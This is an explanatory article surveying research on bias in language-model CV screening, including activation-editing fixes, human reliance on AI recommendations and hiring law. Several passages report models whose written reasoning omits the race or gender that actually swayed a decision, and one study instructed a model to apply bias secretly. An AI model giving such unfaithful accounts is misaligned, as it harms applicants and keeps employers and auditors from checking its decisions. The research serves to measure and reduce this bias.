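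Much of the gender signal came from the noun the models chose for the person. They tended to call women *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for specialist. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used *Fachmann*, which the researchers had changed to a form covering both genders, and Gemini used *Profi*, short for professional. Treating all these words as one would have removed the strongest clues, though perhaps not all of them. The Bocconi team's classifier also recognised gender in model-written CVs after the names were removed.

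An instruction to ignore gender would probably not lead a model to discount *Fachkraft*, since the word applies to anyone. But Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the choice of word changes an applicant's chances. Their program also learned the pattern from hundreds of labelled CVs, and a screening model may never learn it.

### Removing names before the model sees them

If a model cannot reliably ignore a name, the employer can delete it first, and existing software can do this well. In a Japanese hiring test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an open-source filter from OpenAI found every applicant's name and replaced it with a placeholder before the prompt reached the model.

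Deleting names removes any effect of the names themselves. When Rozado replaced them with neutral labels, the models' preference for women disappeared. The employer has to remove the name from every application, because some models score a CV marked "Name Redacted" higher than one with a name. The employer also has to remove titles, pronouns and any email address that contains the name.

Deciding how much else to delete is harder. Removing languages, colleges and activities would hide more of an applicant's background, but it would also hide evidence that the applicant can speak to customers or lead a team. If an employer removed these sections from only some CVs, those applicants would probably be at a disadvantage, since the models in Tan and colleagues' test preferred the longer versions. As a compromise, an employer could keep only the details the job requires, and decide what those are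 before reading any applications.

Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants who use a chatbot to write their CVs leave their name and other demographic details out of the prompt. The chatbot is then less likely to use wording that differs between men and women and so reveals the applicant's gender. The applicant can add the name afterwards.

### Which failures the argument can explain

Failure to detect the attribute cannot explain most of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found with names. The commercial models' racial gaps grew when company details were added to the simple prompts to make them realistic. The names, pronouns and anti-bias instructions stayed the same, so the names were no harder to recognise. The longer prompt might have drawn the model's attention away from the instruction, but that would be a failure to apply the instruction, not to detect race.

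Gender is an even clearer case, because the CVs had pronouns next to the name and GPT-4o still favoured women. Making an attribute more obvious does not necessarily reduce bias. In Rozado's experiment, which did not depend on an anti-bias instruction, stating each applicant's gender slightly increased the preference for women. Wang and colleagues stated race, gender and disability near the top of every CV, and the models' choices still varied with all three.

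The argument is more plausible for cues that a model associates with something other than the protected attribute, such as a disability award that it classifies as advocacy. It may also apply to faint cues in hobbies or wording, if they affect the score directly. There is so far no evidence that they do in the *Fachkraft* pattern.

None of these studies tests the argument directly. Researchers could do so by giving a model an anti-bias instruction, having it score matched CVs, and then asking the same model in a separate request to list every detail that might reveal a protected attribute. If failed detection is the cause, the remaining bias should come mainly from details missing from the list. If details on the list affect the scores just as much, the model can recognise those details but is failing to discount them.

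## Why a detected attribute can still affect the decision

A model that recognises an applicant's race or gender can still be influenced by it after being told to ignore it, and its written reasoning often doesn't mention the attribute. The instruction can also make the model overcorrect or undercorrect, and a model that answers direct questions fairly may still choose unfairly between people. Experiments have documented these patterns but mostly haven't established their causes. Another approach is to edit the model's activations so that less information about the attribute can reach the decision.

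### Reasoning that leaves the attribute out

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet for signs of bias. In the setting they chose, the model accepted Black applicants and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often, despite an anti-bias instruction. For 63 CVs, changing only the name and pronouns changed the model's decision. The reasoning for these decisions never acknowledged race or gender.

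They published one pair in full. The CV belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military and government. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. In both explanations, it cited the applicant's technical and leadership experience as strengths and listed the government background and the CV's format as concerns. For Williams, it concluded that the experience made her worth interviewing "despite some format issues". For Baker, it gave the "outdated resume format" and the government background as reasons for rejection. It also listed a missing location as a problem, but only for Baker.

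A recruiter who read only one explanation would find nothing suspicious, because the bias shows only when the two are compared. In some of the 63 cases, the change may have been random, with no demographic influence to report, but randomness cannot explain a gap of 10 points.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on the same collection of CVs with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. One language model proposed attributes that might affect the decision and, for each one, wrote two versions of each CV, with and without the attribute. The model under test judged both versions. Where its decisions differed, another language model checked whether the tested model's reasoning had cited the attribute. The researchers called an influence unreported if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of those cases. Even a remark that the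 attribute was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

Five of the seven models favoured women while seldom reporting it, and five favoured Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. In a separate loan test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its responses mentioned religion as a factor in 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

The method seems more likely to miss unreported bias than to detect bias that isn't there. The checking model agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and when it disagreed, it more often found mentions where people saw none. When the researchers told an open model, Gemma 3 27B, to apply a bias secretly, the method detected 34 of 40 cases.

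xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast behaved differently from the other models because it often discussed demographics openly. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and described one applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". It nonetheless favoured Black-sounding names by about three points on some versions of the hiring test. Openness about an attribute is therefore no guarantee that the model discounts it.

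These experiments show that written reasoning can omit something that changed the decision, but they don't explain why. Karvonen and Marks suggest that models can judge a CV without working through it in writing, so the text may only justify a decision the model would have reached anyway. On harder problems, where the model needs the written steps, the reasoning might be more faithful. They also found signs of race and gender in the models' activations when the written reasoning mentioned neither, but they call this analysis exploratory because it covered few models and involved many choices that could have shaped the result.

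Leaving the attribute out of the explanation may be why anti-bias instructions fail, but this is also a conjecture. A model that wrote "she is a woman, which must not count" might correct itself, but Grok's results give little reason to expect this. Because the model's explanations omit the attribute, an employer cannot use them to check whether an instruction worked.

### Correcting by the wrong amount

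To ignore an applicant's gender, a model has to give the answer it would have given without knowing the gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* measures how close models come to this, using 65 yes-or-no scenarios adapted from Tamkin and colleagues. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a "blind" version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between a model's answer to a version that states race and gender and its answer to the blind one.

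| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, although the average advantage of particular groups mostly shrank. Both can happen because opposite biases cancel out in an average. Suppose a model favours women by 1 point in each of two scenarios. If an instruction makes it favour women by 3 points in one and men by 3 points in the other, the average bias falls to zero, but both answers are further from neutral.

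Instructions sometimes reversed which gender a model favoured. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, but favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender. Qwen slightly favoured women in the same scenario, by 0.22, but favoured men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

GPT-4.1 also overcorrected for a bias unrelated to demographics. When it judged 60 disputes between the user and someone else, it favoured whichever side the user claimed to be on, by an average of 9.34. When told not to favour the user, it favoured the other side by 5.94.

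The distances in the table make the problem look larger than it would be in practice. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 99.99%, a shift of 3.85 can still leave it at 99.5%, so many of these shifts would not change a decision. Part of the distance came from a general shift towards "yes", which does not favour any group. The scenarios were also short descriptions rather than CVs.

The researchers propose that models, like people, cannot work out what they would have decided without a piece of information, so they can only offset whatever bias they assume they have. The reversals fit this explanation, but the experiment did not show that the models estimate their own bias. An instruction that mentions discrimination might instead change how a model reads the case.

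An instruction can also change how strict a model is. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on short invented profiles with a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. It tried Asian, Black, Latino and White names on each profile and took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Its bias score is the average of these standard deviations times 100, which ranges from 0, when the name never changes the decision, to 50, when the model always accepts two of the races and rejects the other two.

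In the hiring task, an instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's score from 8.55 to 20.34 and lowered its acceptance rate by 20 points. When told it was "very important" that race not influence the decision, Gemma rejected everyone, which brought its score to zero. The simpler instruction cut Llama's score from 26.79 to 1.79, mainly because Llama then accepted nearly everyone.

These results may not apply to ChatGPT. Both models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and Nguyen and Tan deliberately chose prompts that produced racial differences.

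### Fair answers to direct questions, biased choices

A model can also reject prejudice when asked about it and still follow stereotypes when it makes a choice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. One contained questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough. GPT-4 correctly declined to pick anyone 98% of the time. It also showed little bias in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

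They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with words. In the version for language models, the model receives a mixed list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. With the labels "girl" and "boy" and the names of school subjects, the score is:

score = share of "girl" words that are humanities + share of "boy" words that are sciences − 1

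A balanced answer scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another response, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

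Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write short profiles of two applicants and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for the lower-status job. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 assessed one person at a time. For instance, its answer was yes to women studying science in 91% of cases and to women studying humanities in 100%.

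The model had to give each job to a different person, so the result may exaggerate the bias, as in Chen and Xiao's comparisons without ties.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast in models including ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with little stereotyping in direct tests but strong stereotyping in indirect ones. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, studied ten models and found that a refusal can hide preferences between groups, so a test that counts refusals as fair can miss them. They asked general questions about groups, so their findings do not show that these hidden preferences affect CV scores.

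Asking a model to check its own answers gives mixed results. GPT-4 mostly failed to detect the bias in its responses when Bai and colleagues had it review them. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when prompted to reconsider them. A model may therefore have the information needed to recognise the problem but not use it the first time.

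Newer models still show biased associations, but reasoning reduces them in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test for 15 stereotypes, with and without having the models reason before answering.

| Developer | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
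| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI scores come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them. Gemini's score hardly changed, although reasoning had almost eliminated its racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. So bias in word associations is a poor guide to bias in CV screening.

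The word test shows negative associations with Black people, but most recent models that show a racial gap in CV screening favour Black applicants. Bai and colleagues did find that a one-point increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed.

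Researchers have not settled why direct and indirect tests give different results. Bai and colleagues offer only hypotheses. One is that post-training may strengthen a model's biases when it compares two options, because post-training often relies on people comparing two answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training models to align with human values makes them less aware of race and so increases implicit bias. If this is right, some of these failures occur because the model does not detect race.

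### Editing the activations

Researchers can change the activations that represent an attribute instead of telling the model to ignore it. At each layer, or stage of processing, the activations for each piece of text form a vector of thousands of numbers. Research suggests that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so that shifting a vector in one of those directions makes the model treat the text as, for example, more male or more female.

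Karvonen and Marks first ran a model on invented scenarios about Black and White people, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂. The difference between them indicates the direction that separates the groups. Because some of the numbers vary much more than others, the researchers divided each entry of the difference by its usual spread, σ, and then scaled the result to length 1:

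*u* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/σ, scaled to length 1

The projection of a vector *v* onto *u*, written ⟨*v*, *u*⟩, measures how far *v* lies along this direction. The neutral point *b* is halfway between the projections of the two groups' averages:

*b* = ½(⟨*r*₁, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₂, *u*⟩)

As the model reads a CV and writes its answer, the edit replaces every activation vector *v* with:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

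The researchers calculated a separate direction for gender and applied both corrections at every layer, without retraining the model.

An example with only two numbers shows what the formula does. Let *u* be (1, 0), so the first number is the projection, and suppose the two groups' averages have projections of 3 and 1. The midpoint *b* is 2. An applicant's vector is (2.8, 4), where the second number might represent work experience. The projection is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 0.8 times *u*:

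*v*′ = (2.8, 4) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (2, 4)

An applicant at (1.3, 4) would also end up at (2, 4). The edited vectors no longer differ along the direction that separated the groups, and each vector's second number is unchanged.

Setting the first number to zero would also make the two applicants identical, but zero is well outside the usual range of about 1 to 3. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that this simpler edit worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

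If a name or hobby also changes the second number in the formula, the edit leaves that difference in place. For example, a model that gives extra credit for sailing could keep doing so if it represents sailing separately from race and gender.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The edit reduced racial and gender gaps in all four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested, typically to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It worked with details from different companies, with the rule to accept only the top 10% of applicants, and in the test with historically Black colleges.

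To check whether the edit had damaged the models, the researchers ran them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the edit. They also compared acceptance rates under the realistic hiring prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
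| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the model had a racial gap of 12 points, about the largest average they report, raising White applicants to the level of Black applicants would lift the overall rate by only 6 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 6. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient in general. With the simple prompt, where there was little bias to remove, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

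The tests covered only Black and White applicants, men and women, and CVs from information technology. Karvonen and Marks did not try the edit on disability, which may be harder to handle with a single direction. Autism and blindness have little in common, and in Glazko and colleagues' experiment GPT-4 ranked CVs mentioning autism differently from those mentioning blindness. A direction averaged over many conditions might therefore fit none of them well. Karvonen and Marks suggest that using several directions together could cover more complex attributes.

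Removing information about disability from a model's activations could also stop it from detecting when a job requirement, such as a driving licence, is an unnecessary barrier to disabled applicants.

### Whether an edit carries over to other prompts

An edit is useful to an employer only if it still works when the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from short invented scenarios and successfully applied them to real CVs. Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different method.

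Researchers looked for the part of a model's activations that represents race by swapping parts of the activations between two applicants. If swapping a part has the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names, that part probably represents race. For Gemma 2B, they chose a part with 500 of a layer's 2,048 dimensions and replaced each applicant's values there with the average over all races. This cut the bias score by 58% in a university admissions task and by 38% in hiring.

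The edit overshot somewhat in admissions. Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names before the edit, and 58% and 63% afterwards.

Editing the part found for admissions reduced the score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67. This is less impressive than it looks, because deleting 500 random dimensions reduced the score to 3.95. When the admissions profiles were bulleted lists instead of sentences, the edit lowered Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%, which made it useless. When the profiles stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias, but averaging the entire layer worked about as well. The results for Llama were weaker.

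Several differences between the studies could explain why one edit transferred better. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion. Karvonen and Marks also edited a single direction for each attribute throughout the model, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer and only at the end of the prompt. Neither study shows which difference mattered, so an employer would have to retest an edit after changing the model or the prompt.

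### When the employer cannot edit the model

An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can edit its activations, but only OpenAI could do this for ChatGPT.

Customers can instead have the model query a fresh copy of itself, as in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. When the researchers showed two models how a copy had answered a version of the prompt without race and gender, both mostly adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to these blind answers than with any instruction alone, and no group had a significant advantage.

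In that test, the researchers had removed the race and gender themselves. An employer who can do the same with a CV can simply use the copy's answer. The tool would be more useful if the model removed the details itself, but GPT-4.1 queried a copy in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, 35% when told to answer as if it did not know them, and almost none when told only not to discriminate. Employers who want a blind assessment therefore need software that always requests one, rather than relying on an anti-bias instruction.

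## What tests of a model show about real hiring systems

A matched-CV test measures how a name or other cue changes one model's answer to one prompt, but a hiring system has more steps. A vendor may delete the name before the model reads the CV, or add company details like those that widened the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. The outcome also depends on the employer's cutoff, the strength of the other applicants, and whether a recruiter overrules the model. Each of these can shrink a gap that the test found or create one that it could not detect.

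### Cutoffs and competition

An invented example shows how much depends on the cutoff. Groups A and B each have 100 equally qualified applicants. In group A, 30 people score 80, 40 score 70 and 30 score 60. The model gives everyone in group B one point less, so their scores are 79, 69 and 59.

| Cutoff | Invited from A | Invited from B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |
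| 75 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 30 | 0 | 0.00 |

The one-point difference has no effect when the cutoff is 65 or 75, but when it is 80, the difference excludes all of group B. The effect is so abrupt because the scores are bunched, as GPT-3.5's were in Lippens's experiment. If the scores were spread evenly over 40 points, losing one point would keep about 2.5 of the 100 applicants from getting an interview at any cutoff within that range.

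Many employers interview a fixed number of applicants instead of setting a cutoff score. If the employer interviewed the 30 highest scorers, all 30 would be from group A, but if it interviewed 60, each group would get 30 places. An auditor who doesn't know the employer's cutoff can calculate the ratio at several possible cutoffs, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* does.

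### When a person makes the final choice

A recruiter could in principle correct a biased recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this, in an experiment with 528 participants recruited online in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, all with men's names, and choose three applicants to interview. Two of the four qualified applicants were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which a participant chose him, so in every remaining trial the participant chose two applicants from one group and one from the other.

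Participants first chose applicants without help and then saw simulated AI recommendations. The strongly biased version recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The moderate version either copied or reversed the preference for White applicants that the researchers had measured in three embedding models. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose both White applicants.

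| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Strongly favouring White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Strongly favouring the other group | 9% | 14% |

The 90% figure implies that each White applicant had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. The ratio is 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold. The figure does not mean that 90% of the chosen applicants were White, since even the disfavoured group always got at least one place.

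The AI influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as poor. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other group. Before choosing applicants, some participants took an Implicit Association Test similar to those used in workplace bias training. The researchers report that this raised the selection of applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

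The participants were not professional recruiters, and the four qualified CVs were about equally good, so they could follow the AI without choosing a weaker applicant. A recruiter might overrule it more often when one applicant is clearly stronger. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer. Searching independently may protect against a model's bias better than reviewing its suggestions.

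### Disparities that pooled data hide

Some screening systems don't use names, so a tester can't change the name to check for bias. The company pymetrics had applicants play computer games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, it trained a model (not a language model) to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

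*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million of these applications, submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data.

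The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, about 82 (10.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the same was true of 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of their applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* mistakenly gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. The shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position are 31% and 19%.

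Pooling can hide these disparities because opposite gaps cancel out, as the Bocconi team found for gender. It can also hide them when every gap has the same direction, if the groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, a vendor screens for two positions:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 200 (90%) | 520 of 800 (65%) | 0.72 |
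| Finance | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 1.00 |

The model recommends a smaller share of Black applicants than White applicants for each job. But most Black applicants apply for the warehouse job, where the model recommends a larger share of applicants, so the two groups have the same overall recommendation rate.

A low ratio alone does not prove illegal discrimination, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have performed. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the researchers probably missed some affected positions. The sizes of these disparities are not evidence about ChatGPT, but any vendor that pools results from many employers can hide disparities in the same way.

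When many employers use the same vendor, their rejections also become less independent. In a simulation with pymetrics' models, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rejections by different employers matched what independent decisions would produce.

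### Stereotypes formed from hiring results

A test that uses separate requests cannot detect a bias that a model develops while making a series of hiring decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of bias in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people.

In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a vacancy by choosing among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). It then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the prompt left this out. A model that hired a Tufa doctor would usually see a success, and if it kept choosing Tufa doctors, it would never discover that the other groups were just as good at the job.

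The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes, such as those that people see as requiring both competence and warmth. They measured how far each group was concentrated in particular classes. If *p*ⱼ is the share of a group's hires in class *j*, then:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄)

stratification = 2 − average *H* over the four groups

A group spread evenly over the classes has an *H* of 2, and a group confined to one class has an *H* of 0, so the stratification score runs from 0 to 2. Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly, and human players scored 0.84. The most advanced models tested averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models generally stratified more than their predecessors. Which group ended up in each kind of job varied from game to game, so most of the pattern came from early results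 rather than from associations with the invented names.

The game probably exaggerates the risk in real hiring. With a 90% success rate, a model loses almost nothing by repeating a choice, and stratification fell when the researchers lowered the rate to 10%. The model was also given no information about the applicants except their group. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced stratification in most models. The effect also requires a record of how earlier hires turned out, so software that sends each CV in a separate request without that history would avoid it.

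Telling the models to "try to be fair" helped only sometimes. Offering them extra points for hiring from varied groups worked much better and brought most models below the score for random hiring. An employer could not safely copy this, because rewarding a hire because of the applicant's race would itself be disparate treatment under US law.

### Who can test which part

No single party controls the whole system. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how control and information are divided:

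| Party | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Design and adapt the algorithm | Knowledge of how each employer uses it |
| Employer | Choose the product and its settings | Access to the vendor's algorithm |
| Auditor | Evaluate the system independently | Full access to proprietary software and training data |
| Regulator | Make and enforce rules | Technical expertise and reach across jurisdictions |
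| Applicant | Complain or contest a decision | Scores and filtering criteria |

A program that extracts information from CVs may show no bias on its own but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking model and cutoff. The vendor and the employer can then each believe they comply with the law. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even with full cooperation, no single party could see enough to audit the combined system.

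Detecting a disparity is easier than tracing it to its cause. An employer can submit matched CVs to its own hiring system, with its usual settings, and record which ones get through. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or someone changes the cutoff. Outside researchers can test ChatGPT's models, but they rarely have access to an employer's complete system.

### The Workday case

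*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, concerns whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the hiring decisions. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination to proceed (Insurance Journal, 2026). The California claims can include non-Californians who applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

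The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for a collective age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse class actions on the other claims. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged" and argued that two companies had built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer configures them. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

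To support the disparate impact claims, the plaintiffs need records of real applicants that show whom the software screened and how each group fared. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin said in 2025 that the plaintiffs could address disparate impact with common evidence, however much weight individual employers gave the recommendations. The pymetrics study suggests that an analysis of these records should also examine each position separately. A matched-CV test of ChatGPT would be weak evidence because it involves a different product, but a matched test of Workday's own features could help show disparate treatment.

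In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order has not ended private lawsuits such as this one.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Auditors calculate the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For tools that score candidates, the city's rules base the ratio on the share of each group scoring above the median, which may not be the employer's cutoff.

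This requires outcome data by sex and race, not a matched-CV test. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance appears to let vendors merge data from several employers, which could hide disparities, as it did at pymetrics. Ratios from small samples are also unreliable. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in one audit of language models, they were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so the researchers used matched applications instead.

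Compliance has been poor. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit report. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers have discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. The law places no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

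### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The requirements for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Sharma and Molamohammadi explain that providers will have to use representative data, document its sources, manage risks and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Employers will have to monitor outcomes, tell applicants about AI screening and ensure human oversight. These duties require more kinds of evidence than New York's ratio, including records of how the provider built the system and how it performs in use. Providers could use matched-CV tests as part of their risk management.

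Human oversight needs testing too. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran the experiment with biased recommendations, argues that rules requiring a person in the process do not solve the problem. An employer could test whether the model's recommendations change recruiters' decisions by having them assess some applications before and after seeing the recommendation.
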